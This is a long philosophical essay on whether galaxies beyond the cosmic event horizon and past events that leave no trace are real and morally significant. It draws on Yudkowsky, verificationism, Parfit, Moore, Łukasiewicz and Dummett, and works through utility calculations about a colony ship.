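Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that adding matter can make a program longer, because the program may have to list where the particles started. Yudkowsky had already conceded this for models whose predictions depend on exact initial conditions. The program may also have to specify where in the universe we are, but this need not add much length. Ord estimates that there are about 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe and 20 billion in the affectable part. Picking ours out of 400 billion instead of 20 billion takes only $\log_2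 20 \approx 4.3$ extra bits. Another commenter thought that the program may need even fewer, because it only has to include enough detail to predict our next observation.

The argument supports belief in the far region more strongly than belief in any particular thing there. Known laws, together with the evidence that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, imply that there are galaxies beyond the horizon, but we can't infer from them whether a given planet there has happy inhabitants. Someone who cares about those inhabitants has to work with probabilities, which evidence from nearby can change. If astronomers found life on many planets near the Earth, for example, it would be reasonable to expect more life beyond the horizon too.

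### Reference along causal links

Saying that far galaxies probably exist doesn't explain how our words can be about them. Yudkowsky took up this question four years later in *The Fabric of Real Things*. He proposes that a statement can be true or false of our universe only if it concerns something we can locate by following causal links from ourselves, in either direction. A spaceship that crosses the horizon may never affect us again, but we can trace the light in our eyes back to the shipyard and then forward to the ship. We know that the forward link exists because we have seen in other cases that objects don't spontaneously vanish.

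The same method also works for galaxies. We can trace the old light from a galaxy back to its source and then follow the galaxy forwards to the present. Even places whose light has never reached us can share a cause with us. By Ord's calculation, events that have affected us can also affect places up to 109.3 billion light years away, and a causal chain that switches more times between going back and going forwards in time can reach farther. Alice did the same on a small scale when she went back to the day of the swap to identify the painting's provenance in Bob's model.

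Under the proposal, a world with no causal connection to ours could not make any of our statements true or false. But several readers raised a difficulty. Yudkowsky bases his account of causes on a method for drawing conclusions from probabilities, and probabilities describe what an observer believes. If causation is only a tool for observers with limited knowledge, then following causal links takes us from one part of our model to another, and it isn't obvious that we ever reach the galaxy itself. A defender can reply that the same would be true of a chair in the next room, which is a good reply to anyone who believes the chair exists.

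### The verificationist reply

*This Territory Does Not Exist*, a 2020 essay, argues that Yudkowsky's case misses its target. It holds that "the photon exists" has no meaning beyond its role in a model that predicts what we will experience, so saying that the photon has ceased to exist is equally meaningless. The essay applies this to bricks, electrons and our world as a whole, but allows that people may go on saying such things exist, as a convenient shorthand for their expectations.

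On this view, the simplicity of the equations doesn't help, because according to the essay, we learn nothing about the territory from a simpler map. Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging over many programs that contain quite different things, so it provides no single list of what exists. Believing that certain equations describe the universe already goes beyond believing that they describe our expectations, and to a verificationist, this is the step where Yudkowsky adds something unobservable.

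This last point is correct, and it identifies the premise Yudkowsky needs, which is that well-tested laws describe the world, including the parts that nobody will observe. The photon's survival follows from that premise. But no experiment could support the premise against a rival who uses the same laws only to predict observations, because both would expect the same results. Commenters defended the premise by arguing that a real world explains why prediction works at all. The essay's author replied that one can reach the same conclusion from the fact that inductive formulas predict observations well, though this restates the success of prediction more than it explains it.

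The verificationist needs a different premise, that a claim about what exists has meaning only if it changes what somebody expects to experience. An old objection is that this principle fails its own test, since it doesn't change what anybody expects to experience. The essay partly avoids the objection by applying the principle only to claims about what "actually exists". A milder verificationism would still count claims about the far galaxies as meaningful. Many logical positivists allowed statements that combine ideas with a clear link to experience, such as "star", "planet" and "20 billion light years away", even if nobody could check the combined statement.

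The essay acknowledges that the strong version of verificationism also makes other people's inner experiences meaningless, and so makes it hard to say why altruism is good. It says that everything probably "adds up to normality", meaning that ordinary kindness will somehow survive, and with it the case for sending out a colony ship. But then the argument does not depend on the horizon, because a strong verificationist has no more reason to disregard a distant galaxy than a neighbour's headache. Anyone who thinks the headache is real whether or not they ever hear about it has already rejected strong verificationism.

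### Two kinds of simplicity

Yudkowsky's argument and the theory of causal states both appeal to Occam's razor, but they treat the far region in opposite ways. Solomonoff induction prefers short programs regardless of how much memory they use, whereas statistical complexity measures only memory. Suppose a model records whether each of the roughly 380 billion observable galaxies outside the affectable universe has intelligent life now. If each answer were independent and equally likely to be yes or no, the record would take about 380 billion bits of memory but almost no extra code. The simplest set of laws therefore includes the far region, but the smallest state that predicts what an observer on Earth will see leaves it out.

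Cosmologists who only want to explain their data can leave the present state of galaxies beyond the event horizon out of their calculations. *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) concludes that event horizons are irrelevant to observational cosmology, because what we see depends on our past and not on which signals will never reach us. This is a sound reason to omit those galaxies from a calculation, but it is not evidence that they don't exist.

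An agent can use both kinds of simplicity, one to choose its laws and the other to decide what to keep in memory. But it goes wrong if it treats the contents of its memory as a list of everything that exists. Even a short program doesn't settle what exists. A program that computes only the light about to reach the Earth might be nearly as short as one that simulates every galaxy, and its output would be identical. The agent can infer the far galaxies from the first program only by assuming that its equations also hold where the program never applies them, and the verificationist rejects that assumption.

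## People who have left all causal contact

Nobody on Earth can do anything for the inhabitants of a galaxy beyond the event horizon, but someone on Earth equips the ship that carries Yudkowsky's colonists. That person's choice of equipment may decide how many colonists survive, although the person will never find out.

### Influence without feedback

A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* describes the causal structure exactly. The colony lies in the future light cone of the sender's present self, which is the region a signal leaving now could reach, but no later self of the sender lies in the colony's future light cone. Write $x \prec y$ if a signal from event $x$ could reach event $y$. Let $s$ be the launch and $c$ any event in the colony after the ship has crossed the horizon. Then

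$$s \prec c, \quad \text{but } c \not\prec w \text{ for every moment } w \text{ of the sender's life.}$$

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, people can affect distant events whose light will never reach them, however long they wait at home. In a space that didn't expand, that light would eventually arrive. By Ord's figures, a ship that left now at almost the speed of light could reach a place between 8.2 and 16.5 billion light years away, but no signal it sent from there would ever get back. If galaxies are about equally common everywhere, $1 - (8.2/16.5)^3 \approx 88\%$ of the galaxies still within reach are in this range.

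### What better life support is worth

Suppose there are 1,000 colonists. Better life support would raise each one's chance of surviving after the crossing from 0.5 to 0.9. It costs the sender one unit of utility, and each survivor is also worth one unit. For a utility function over the colonists, buying the system changes expected utility by

$$(1000 \times 0.9 - 1) - 1000 \times 0.5 = 399,$$

which is a gain of 400 expected lives less the cost.

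A second utility function depends only on what the sender will observe. If the ship would send the same signals before the crossing with either system, choosing the better system changes this function by $-1$. A sender with this function needn't be mistaken about anything, because both senders believe that the better system would save about 400 people. With a million colonists, the first function would count 400,000 extra lives, while the second would still change by only $-1$.

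Yudkowsky's original question, whether the colony is worth founding, depends partly on whether it is good to create happy people, because some of its inhabitants would not otherwise exist. The life support example avoids that problem because the passengers already exist.

Another commenter on the essay proposes ignoring any model of reality in which all actions are equally good, however probable the model is. This rule would not lead the sender to ignore the colonists, because their fate greatly affects what the sender should buy, even though it doesn't affect what the sender should expect to see.

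### An agent that rebuilds its model

An agent can also start out caring about the colonists and stop caring about them as its model shrinks. Suppose every day it builds the predictive quotient of its world model and gives each merged state the average utility of the histories in it. It then chooses the action that leads to the best state the next day. As with the swapped painting, its memories don't count as data.

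Suppose also that the ship will send home reports listing the equipment on board. At launch, histories with and without the better life support predict different reports, so they belong to different states, worth 900 and 500 respectively. The agent buys the better life support, even though it will save lives only after the crossing.

Years later, shortly before the crossing, the agent learns that a valve on the ship will eventually fail and reduce the colonists' chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.5. Sending a warning would take an evening's work. The warning would arrive in time for them to replace the valve, but no reply could ever reach Earth. Nothing the agent observes afterwards will depend on whether it sent the warning, so by the next day the two histories belong to the same state. In the new model the warning is worth nothing, so the agent doesn't send it, even though its original utility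 function would value the warning at 400 expected lives.

Old reports from the ship are still arriving at this point. The agent can tell from them whether the ship has the better life support, so it still values that equipment while ignoring the valve. It would also value the warning if its radio printed a receipt that the agent might reread, like the collector's slip of paper, so whether 400 people live could depend on whether the agent keeps a printed receipt.

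The signals eventually stop, because a real ship gives off a finite number of photons before it crosses the horizon, and one of them is the last to arrive. This is true even though, as some commenters point out, the ship would seem from Earth to slow down and never quite cross, since light from its last moments inside the horizon takes longer and longer to arrive. After the last photon, a thriving colony and a dead one are the same state in the agent's model. Looking further ahead wouldn't help, because an agent that judged its options by its state after the last signal would see no value in the life support even at launch.

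In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes some desires as conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like swimming then. Other desires don't have this condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, even if he has stopped caring by the time she does. He knows that his desire won't last and that they will never meet again.

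Most people who saw friends off on the ship would presumably have this unconditional wish for them to live. If these people knew they would later become agents that rebuild their models every day, they would have good reason to set up a machine that sends warnings automatically.

### The case for disregarding the colonists

A sender who doesn't want to pay for the life support could argue as follows:

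1. After the crossing, nothing that happens to the colonists will affect anything the sender observes.
2. Nobody has a reason to care about something that will never affect anything they observe.
3. So the sender has no reason to care what happens to the colonists after the crossing.
4. The better life support makes a difference only after the crossing, so the sender has no reason to pay for it.

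The first premise is true if the horizon is permanent. The sender might enjoy having helped, but the enjoyment would be the same if the system broke down the day after the crossing.

The second premise needs a defence, and one is that the colonists stop existing, at least as far as the sender is concerned. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says something like this about the photon. On this view, existence is a relationship between things, not a property that a thing has by itself. The photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky when it can no longer interact with him, and whether it exists relative to anything else is "utterly irrelevant". But the colonists go on interacting with one another, so they still exist relative to one another, and the view doesn't imply that they die. It implies only that the sender may ignore them if nothing matters except what exists relative to the sender, and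 that assumption is very close to the premise the view was meant to support.

Strong verificationism has trouble with this case too. In the discussion of *This Territory Does Not Exist*, its author says that the view shouldn't affect anyone's decisions "unless your decisions hinge on incoherent claims". The decision about life support depends on whether the colonists will survive, and by the author's standards that claim is incoherent, because their survival makes no difference to what the sender can expect to experience. So either verificationism changes what the sender should do, or a claim that predicts nothing for the sender can still guide a decision.

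Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay tests the second premise by imagining a person locked in a black box that will torture them for 50 years and then destroy all the evidence, so that nobody can ever observe what happened. The commenter considers the box as invisible as the departed photon but still gives it a distinct negative value. If the second premise were true, someone offered a penny to switch on such a box would have no reason to refuse.

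The comparison is exact only if the box is impossible to open, and physics may not allow anyone to destroy evidence so completely. One could also object that the example merely appeals to a feeling, which people have because someone usually finds the box in real life. That might explain why the feeling is so strong, but it doesn't show that the victim's pain matters only if somebody finds out. Anyone who makes the objection still has to say whether they would take the penny.

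The same commenter points out that people can't interact with their future selves either. Hunger leads a person to "manufacture" a well-fed future self, much as compassion leads them to produce a happier version of someone else. In both cases, the present person can affect the future one, but the future one can't affect the present one.

The natural reply is that tomorrow's self is the same person, so what it observes counts. The second premise then relies on differences between people being important and differences between times being unimportant. Parfit attacks this combination in his criticism of the Self-interest Theory, according to which people should give equal weight to all their own present and future desires. He argues that if someone may ignore a desire because it is another person's, it is hard to see why they may not also ignore a desire because they don't have it now. A defender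 can answer that differences between people matter more than differences between times, but would need a separate argument for this.

### Whether the sender has to benefit

Another defence of the second premise is that people have reason to care only about what makes their own lives go better. One of Parfit's examples may seem to support this defence. In it, he meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and comes to want very strongly that the stranger recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* quotes the 1987 printing, in which the cure happens "unknown to me". Parfit finds it implausible that the cure makes his own life go better, so he rejects the theory that fulfilling any of a person's desires is good for that person.

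But Parfit denies only that the stranger's cure is good for Parfit himself. It is good for the stranger, and Parfit wanted it out of sympathy. The 400 extra lives would also benefit the colonists, and the sender can pay for them as people pay for gifts. If fulfilling any desire did benefit the person who has it, a sender who cared about the colonists would gain overall by buying the life support, so buying it would be no sacrifice. Heathwood notes that the philosopher Mark Overvold proposed a restricted version of the theory to address this problem of self-sacrifice.

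An event may make someone's life go worse even if they never observe it. Parfit discusses what he calls the Success Theory, on which only a person's desires about their own life count. He imagines being an exile who can't communicate with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them without his knowledge, this isn't bad for him on the theory, because his desire was about the child's life. But suppose his children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them. One of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, so on this theory his own life has gone worse, though he will never know. By the same reasoning, an engineer who spent decades designing the ship's life support would have a worse life if it failed after the crossing.

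Parfit adds that if the exile's ignorance makes no difference, it can't matter whether he is dead when his children's lives go wrong, because death only ensures that he will never know. The horizon likewise only ensures that the engineer will never know.

Heathwood objects that the Success Theory excludes a fan's desire for their team to win, although a victory seems good for the fan. He says that the problem of remote desires, meaning desires for things that seem too distant to affect the person's own well-being, still has no generally accepted solution. The sender doesn't need a solution to justify buying the life support, because the colonists are the ones who benefit.

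### Worlds that nobody observes

Some philosophers have argued that nothing has value unless some mind could be aware of it, whatever the interests of the person choosing. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick claimed that no one would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Moore (1903) replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that he did think it rational.

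Moore asks readers to imagine two worlds. One contains everything they most admire, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, in perfect proportion. The other is "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore still thinks it would be better for the beautiful world to exist than the filthy one, and that people would have a duty to produce it if nothing better were possible.

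Moore concedes that nobody is likely to face this choice, and that in practice some greater good will always come before beauty for its own sake. He later abandoned the view, as Lamb (2018) recounts in *The Last Man*. By 1912 he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience.

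The philosopher Richard Routley published a similar example in 1973. The last man to survive the collapse of the world system kills every animal and plant he can, painlessly if possible. Routley meant this as a counterexample to the principle that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others or risk harming themselves irreparably. The last man obeys that principle, at least if "others" means other people, but Routley thinks he acts wrongly. In a second version, a large population knows that radiation has made it the last generation. These people exterminate the wild animals and replace the forests with quarries and plantations, perhaps for reasons that seem good to them, such as keeping everyone employed. Routley thinks they act badly too.

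Lamb points out that Routley's original paper doesn't mention intrinsic value, although later writers often use the example to argue for it. The example is also a less clean test than Moore's, because the animals have feelings, which Sidgwick's principle could count since it requires only "some consciousness or feeling". A last person who destroyed only plants would be a better test.

Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, applied the idea to art. Suppose everyone is certain to die next Christmas Day. Benn thought that anyone who cared about art would have an additional regret if some outstanding works were going to be destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Don Mannison took the opposite side, holding that a world without valuers is a world without values. He also asked what one could say to a large group of people who didn't share Routley's reaction,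 and neither Routley's example nor Moore's provides an answer.

The colonists' claim on the sender doesn't depend on who is right about this.

| Case | Does anyone experience the outcome? | Will the person who makes the choice ever learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colony ship | Yes, the colonists | No |
| Sealed box | Yes, the victim | No |
| Cured stranger | Yes, the stranger | No |
| Moore's two worlds | No | No |
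| Last person | Only the animals, until they die | Only until the last person dies |

Sidgwick holds that value requires some consciousness or feeling, the later Moore that it requires somebody's experience, and Mannison that it requires valuers. The colonists meet all these conditions. Someone who thinks that Moore's heap of filth is no worse than his beautiful world can therefore consistently pay for the colonists' life support. This is true whether or not a predictive model should also account for what the colonists observe.

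To exclude the colonists, a defender would have to require that the sender personally observe them. That would also exclude the stranger on the train and everyone else the sender helps and never hears of again. If the defender required only that the sender be *able* to observe them, the stranger would count again, because the sender could look the stranger up. But the colonists' lives would then stop mattering to the sender when the ship crossed the horizon, even though nothing on board had changed.

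## Past facts that leave no present trace

On 3 October 1066, eleven days before the Battle of Hastings, it either rained on the battlefield or stayed dry. *On Time chez Dummett* (Butterfield 2014) uses this as an example of a simple, observable matter on which we will almost certainly never have any evidence. Someone standing there would have known, but if no trace of that day's weather survives, the answer makes no difference to anything anyone will observe from now on. Whether a trace can ever physically disappear so completely is a separate question. If it can, is there still a fact about whether it rained?

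Hardly anyone today cares about the weather at the Battle of Hastings, but people care about past suffering. Raiders may once have killed everyone in a village and left no sign of it. If there is no fact about whether they did, nobody can be right to regret the killings.

### Peirce and Ayer on what nobody can check

Peirce (1878), in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, proposed that an idea's meaning consists entirely of the practical effects we can conceive it having. Calling something hard, for example, means that many other substances won't scratch it. He imagined a diamond that crystallizes inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, so that nothing ever presses on it. Peirce thought it would not be false to call this diamond soft, because the question concerns how we arrange our language, not any fact.

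Peirce argued that, even with the "buried secrets" of history, nobody can be sure that a meaningful question would remain unanswered if people investigated it for long enough. A few years before he wrote, nobody would have expected to find out what the stars are made of. He needed this answer because he defined truth as the opinion on which all investigators would eventually agree. If they would never agree about whether it rained on some past day, the question has no true answer under his definition.

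This is good advice for historians, but it doesn't cover the case where the evidence really has gone. Peirce points out that someone may fish up a stone from the seabed tomorrow, but not a diamond that has burned. In 1905 he changed his mind and wrote that the diamond really had been hard, since it would have resisted scratching if anyone had tried. That is easy to accept, because the laws that make other diamonds hard apply to this one too, but no such law implies that it rained on 3 October 1066.

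A. J. Ayer, who popularized logical positivism in Britain, gave two accounts of the past. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he treated statements about the past as rules for predicting the experiences that would confirm them, such as what a historian will find in an archive. On this account, a statement about the rain that predicted nothing would have no content. In the early 1950s, in *Statements about the Past*, he argued instead that tense only indicates when the speaker is speaking relative to the event. "It rained" describes the same event that a witness could have described at the time by saying "It is raining", and it is an accident that we live too late to see it. This view is much closer to common sense, but it assumes that there is a definite answer to what a witness would have seen, even if there was no witness and no evidence remains.

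### Łukasiewicz's lapsed facts

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz was willing to say that past facts can disappear. In 1920 he published a three-valued logic, which adds to true and false a third value for what is possible or undetermined (Chlastawa 2011, *Indeterminizm Jana Łukasiewicza i jego słabości*). His main concern was the future. He thought that if it is already true that John will be at home at noon tomorrow, then it is already inevitable that John will be there. To avoid this, he held that a statement about the future is true now only if something that exists now will cause the event.

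In *On Determinism*, a lecture he first gave in Warsaw in 1922, Łukasiewicz applied the same rule to the past, holding that a past event is still a fact only while it has effects. Once these have died out, and even an omniscient mind could not infer the event from what exists now, we can't say that it happened, only that it was possible. He found this comforting, because everyone has moments of suffering, and worse ones of guilt, that they would like to remove from existence as well as from memory. He hoped that when all the effects of those moments had run out, perhaps after our deaths, they would no longer be facts.

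The view has a cost in logic. In Łukasiewicz's system, a statement with the value $x$ has a negation with the value $1 - x$, and an "or" statement takes the larger of the values of its two parts. If "It rained" has the middle value of ½, then "It rained or it didn't rain" has the value

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\, 1 - \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac12,$$

so it isn't true either.

Łukasiewicz's view seems to make the past changeable. Woleński (2018), in *Is the Past Determined (Necessary)?*, discusses three conflicting principles: nobody can change the past, people can influence at least part of the future, and every proposition is either true or false. Łukasiewicz gave up the third to keep the future open. But on his view, if someone destroys the last trace of an event, it stops being true that the event happened, which is very close to changing the past.

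### Dummett's challenge

Michael Dummett arrived at a similar view of the past from a theory of meaning in *The Reality of the Past* (1969). He was exploring the view, not recommending it. His challenge is to the realist, who believes that there is a fact about the rain whether or not anyone could ever discover it:

1. To understand a statement is to be able to use it, and people can learn this ability and show that they have it.
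2. People learn the past tense by learning which memories and evidence justify using it, and they show that they understand it by responding to memories and evidence.
3. Neither the learning nor the behaviour requires an idea of truth that goes beyond all possible evidence.
4. So a statement about the past is true only if some evidence would justify it.
5. For many statements about the past there is no evidence either way, and no method is guaranteed to find any.
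6. So we can't assume that each of these statements is either true or false.

Richter (2004) divides the challenge into two demands in *The Reality of Tense*. The realist has to explain how anyone could learn what it is for an undetectable fact to hold, and how they could show that they had learned it. Offering a particular case doesn't help because, as Pataut acknowledges in *Realism, Modality and Truths about the Past*, we can't decide in a particular case whether something is true although there is no evidence for it.

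John McDowell replied that speakers don't have to show their understanding in every case. In his view, someone who understands "It is raining" and uses the past tense correctly when there is evidence also understands "It rained" when there is none. Richter objects that people can understand the parts of a sentence without understanding the whole. Following Wittgenstein, she gives the example of "It is 12 noon on the sun", which may be senseless although each part is familiar. But that sentence goes wrong because noon depends on the sun's position in the sky. Rain at Hastings in 1066 raises no similar problem, since there was a field for the rain to fall on. McDowell's reply therefore seems stronger than Richter allows.

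Dummett distinguished two kinds of anti-realist. The local anti-realist accepts that every statement about the present is true or false but denies this for the past. The global anti-realist applies Dummett's challenge to statements about the present as well. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"* illustrates the local view with the two princes who died in the Tower of London. Suppose that either Richard III or Henry, Earl of Richmond, killed them, and that the surviving evidence can't settle which. Richard is guilty in some histories compatible with the evidence and innocent in others. The local anti-realist counts as true only what holds in all of these histories. "Richard killed them or he didn't" therefore counts as true, which is an advantage over Łukasiewicz's logic, but neither "Richard killed them" nor "Richard didn't kill them" does.

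### The realist's reply and Dummett's answer

The realist appeals to truth-value links, which connect statements made at different times. If "It is raining" is true today, then "It rained yesterday" must be true tomorrow. In the *Guide*'s example, Dummett is in his college room in 1969, and a bomb then falls on Oxford and destroys all evidence of his movements. In 1970 it will still be true that he was in his room, because the link doesn't depend on surviving evidence. According to the realist, people learn how a statement can be true without evidence by grasping such links.

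Richter doubts that the links can do so much, because they connect the truth of two statements without explaining what makes either true. The objection is fair, but the links still cause trouble for the anti-realist. In one of Richter's examples, Emma hears noises in her living room on the night of 31 October 1999 and says so. She then accidentally takes a drug that makes her forget the whole night. No traces of a burglary remain, but the next morning she says, sincerely, that there were noises. An anti-realist who judges each statement by the evidence available when Emma makes it, or later, has to call the first true and the second false, even though the link requires them to have the same truth value.

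Dummett's anti-realist can avoid this by judging both statements at the same time. The revised rule in *The reality of the past* (2023), a lecture handout, is that a past-tense statement is true only if there is evidence for it *now*, regardless of when someone makes it. The evidence supports both of Emma's statements during the night and neither by the next morning, so at any one time the two have the same status.

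But the anti-realist's judgement has changed overnight, even though nobody has discovered a mistake. Dummett suggested that the anti-realist could say that "true" will have a different meaning later, so the two judgements don't contradict each other. Crispin Wright thought this made disagreement across time impossible. If someone in the Stone Age believed that the earth was made of green cheese and someone today denies it, they should contradict each other. Without such contradictions, it is hard to describe the growth of knowledge as the correction of old errors. Likewise, a witness who cries "They are killing the villagers" would not contradict a later historian who denies that it happened.

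Dummett himself disliked the idea that events could be "expunged, not merely from our knowledge, but from reality itself", and he tried to avoid it in his 2002 lectures, published as *Truth and the Past* (2003). One of his reasons came from the bridges of Königsberg. Leonhard Euler had proved that anyone who crosses all of them must cross at least one twice. In Dummett's example, an observer at each bridge leaves after seeing a walker cross it and later reports the crossing without giving a time. The reports establish that the walker crossed every bridge, so he must have crossed one twice, but nobody can now find out which. Dummett concluded that a statement can be true even if we can't verify it, as long as somebody in the right place at the right time *could have*.

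Moretti argues in *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past* that this doesn't solve the problem. Dummett still held that there is a definite answer to what an absent observer would have seen only if something justifies that answer. Suppose you come home to find a dead parrot on the couch and its feathers in the cat's claws. You are then justified in saying that an observer would have seen the cat kill the parrot. Once you have cleaned up and everyone has forgotten the episode, nothing justifies saying so, and the killing vanishes from reality as before. Moretti seems to be right. Dummett could prevent this by holding that the answer remains definite after the evidence has gone, but then he would agree with the realist about the parrot.

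The bridges also help to answer the complaint that nobody can give an example of an atrocity that left no trace. Identifying one would take evidence, but historians could have good evidence that there were some. If they know of many ancient massacres only from a single text or grave that could easily have been lost, then others have probably left no trace. Similarly, we can know that the walker crossed some bridge twice without knowing which one.

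### What presentists can offer

Presentists believe that only present things exist, so they can't say that the rain of 1066 makes it true that it rained that year. Eternalists can, because they think the past is as real as the present.

Presentists could say that present traces, together with the laws of nature, make claims about the past true. This works only if just one history could have led to the present state of the world. If a wet day and a dry day could both have led to it, the traces and laws together don't make either answer true, and presentists are left with the same gaps as Łukasiewicz.

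In 1996 John Bigelow proposed that the world also has present properties that concern its past, such as the property of having once contained rain at Hastings. These would ground every past truth, including the traceless ones. Critics usually object that these properties seem to be the missing facts under another name, since nothing else about the present depends on them. Other presentists deny that a past truth needs any ground in the present. They say it is enough that it rained. This view is simpler, but it means giving up the idea that every truth depends on something that exists.

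Butterfield compares Dummett's anti-realist with the physicist Julian Barbour, who denies that there is any history. Barbour thinks all possible momentary arrangements of the universe are equally real. Some of them, which he calls time capsules, contain records that fit together as if they came from a single past. Butterfield doesn't believe Barbour's theory, but it is a useful warning for presentists. If a moment could contain all our diaries and fossils and have no past, then records alone can't be what makes it true that something happened.

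### Processes that destroy information

The philosopher Derek Turner argued in *Making Prehistory* (2007) that historical scientists often have good theories about how nature destroys the evidence they need. Scientists who know how fossils form, for example, also know how much fossils fail to preserve. Turner gave the colour of dinosaurs as one example of something we would probably never know. Three years later, palaeontologists worked out the colours of some feathered dinosaurs from microscopic pigment structures in their fossils. This doesn't refute his general point, because other evidence may be gone.

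Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, use two mathematical results to describe the loss. One concerns Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the current state and chance. Under fairly mild conditions, the probabilities of a chain's later states approach the same values wherever it started. The other result is the data processing inequality. If the past $X$ affects the present $Z$ only through some state $Y$ in between, then

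$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y),$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one variable provides about another. What the present reveals about the past can never be more than the state in between revealed.

A model with two traits shows how this works. Suppose an ancestor has either trait A or trait B, and at each step its lineage switches to the other trait with a probability of 0.1. After $n$ steps,

$$P(\text{A now} \mid \text{A at the start}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(0.8)^n, \qquad P(\text{A now} \mid \text{B at the start}) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12(0.8)^n.$$

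The difference between the two probabilities is $0.8^n$, so it shrinks by a fifth at each step. If the ancestor was equally likely to have had either trait, the present trait provides the following information about the ancestor's trait.

| Steps | Probability of A now, if the ancestor had A | Probability of A now, if the ancestor had B | Information about the ancestor, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
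| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.446 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.5000000001 | 0.4999999999 | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ |

Some processes destroy information faster than others. The published version of Sober and Steel's paper shows this for populations in which individuals reproduce and die one at a time, and connects it with Darwin's principle that shared adaptations are poor evidence of common ancestry. Something similar happens in the two-trait model if B is an advantage. Suppose lineages switch from A to B with a probability of 0.4 but still switch back with a probability of 0.1. The difference then halves at each step. After ten steps it is about 0.001, compared with 0.107 without selection, and about 80% of lineages have B whatever their ancestor had.

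Having more descendants makes it easier to infer an ancestor's trait. If 1,000 lineages evolve independently from the same ancestor for ten steps without selection, the more common trait among them matches the ancestor's over 99.9% of the time. After 100 steps, it would take about $10^{20}$ lineages for that trait to match 98% of the time.

The difference never quite reaches zero, however, so the ancestor's trait isn't predictively idle, even when no real biologist could hope to infer it. A process makes the starting point idle only if it erases the difference completely, which would happen in a single step of this model if the probability of switching were one half. Even then, the ancestor had one trait or the other. The mathematics describes how little can be inferred from the present about a starting state, and it presupposes that there was one. It doesn't support the idea that a past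 fact stops being true when the evidence for it disappears.

### Forgotten wrongs

Suppose an archivist accidentally burns the only surviving evidence of a massacre, tells no one, and eventually dies, and no other trace remains. If past facts stop being facts once all their traces are gone, her carelessness has removed the massacre from history. It is very hard to believe that this helped the victims or made the past any better.

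Łukasiewicz's comfort has other problems. It is available to murderers as well as to people who have suffered, and a murderer could hasten it by destroying evidence. Forgotten acts of kindness would also stop being facts. And while somebody still remembers their suffering and wants to be free of it, the suffering is still a fact, because the memory is one of its effects. It stops being a fact only after everyone has forgotten it, when nobody can feel relieved that it is gone.

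People care much less about their own pain once it is over, which may tempt them to think that past suffering doesn't matter. In Parfit's best-known example of this attitude, surgeons operate without anaesthetic because they need the patient's help, then make the patient forget the operation. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he has had the operation. A nurse tells him that either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or he will have a one-hour operation later today. He would much rather learn that the ten hours of pain are already over.

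So the patient hopes for the life with nine more hours of agony in it. But he doesn't have to believe that this life contains less suffering, or that yesterday's pain was harmless because he has forgotten it. If the surgeons could have prevented the pain and didn't bother, he would have good reason to be angry. He can judge how bad each life is without regard to where he is in time, even though his hopes depend on it. A utility function defined on whole histories could therefore rank the life with one hour of pain higher while he hopes he is living the other one.

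Parfit also noticed that people seem to treat the pain of those they love differently from their own. In another example, he imagines living in exile and hearing that his dying mother will suffer terribly for several months. The next day he learns that she has in fact already suffered for those months and died. He doesn't think he would be greatly relieved. If most people are like him, then caring less about their own past pain gives them no reason to care less about what happened to the villagers.

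People can judge that a history with a forgotten massacre is worse than one without it, even if the judgement never affects what they do. One could object that regretting the massacre is pointless because nobody can do anything about it, and that may be a good reason not to spend much time on it.

### Why a predictive quotient drops these facts

If the massacre left no trace at all, the history with it and the matching history without it give the same predictions, so a predictive quotient merges them. For an observer who could in principle examine every trace, even a faint one would keep the two histories separate, as the faded slip of paper did for the swapped painting. If the observer can't reach some of the traces, the quotient also merges histories whose differences left only those traces.

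The histories merge at the moment when, according to Łukasiewicz, the fact lapses. The merged state also resembles the local anti-realist's set of possible histories. If the present state fixes the probabilities of everything that will happen next, then all the histories that could have led to it give the same predictions and belong to the same merged state. But someone can merge histories this way without accepting either philosophy. A model can leave out the massacre even if there is a fact about it, just as it can leave out the galaxies beyond the horizon.

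As with the swapped painting, we can give the merged state the average utility of its histories. If a massacre of 1,000 people happened in 1% of them, and each death lowers utility by one unit, the state's value falls by $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$ units. A realist with the same evidence would also expect a loss of 10 units, but would regard this as an estimate of the actual loss, which is either 1,000 units or zero. In the quotient, the loss is 10 units whether or not the massacre happened.

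## Whether any physical fact is truly without trace

A process that involves chance can completely erase its starting point, but under the basic equation of quantum theory, two different states of a closed system never become the same state. A closed system is one that exchanges nothing with anything else. If the whole universe is such a system, then the weather at Hastings in October 1066 must still make some difference to the present state of the world, even if nobody could ever detect it.

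### Why different pasts stay different

Quantum theory represents the state of a system by a vector, written $|\psi\rangle$. The inner product $\langle\phi|\psi\rangle$ measures how alike two states are. It is 0 if a suitable measurement can tell them apart every time, and its size is 1 if no measurement can tell them apart at all. A closed system evolves by an operation $U$ that is unitary, which means that $U^\dagger U = 1$, where $U^\dagger$ is the operation that reverses $U$. Therefore

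$$\langle U\phi|U\psi\rangle = \langle\phi|U^\dagger U|\psi\rangle = \langle\phi|\psi\rangle,$$

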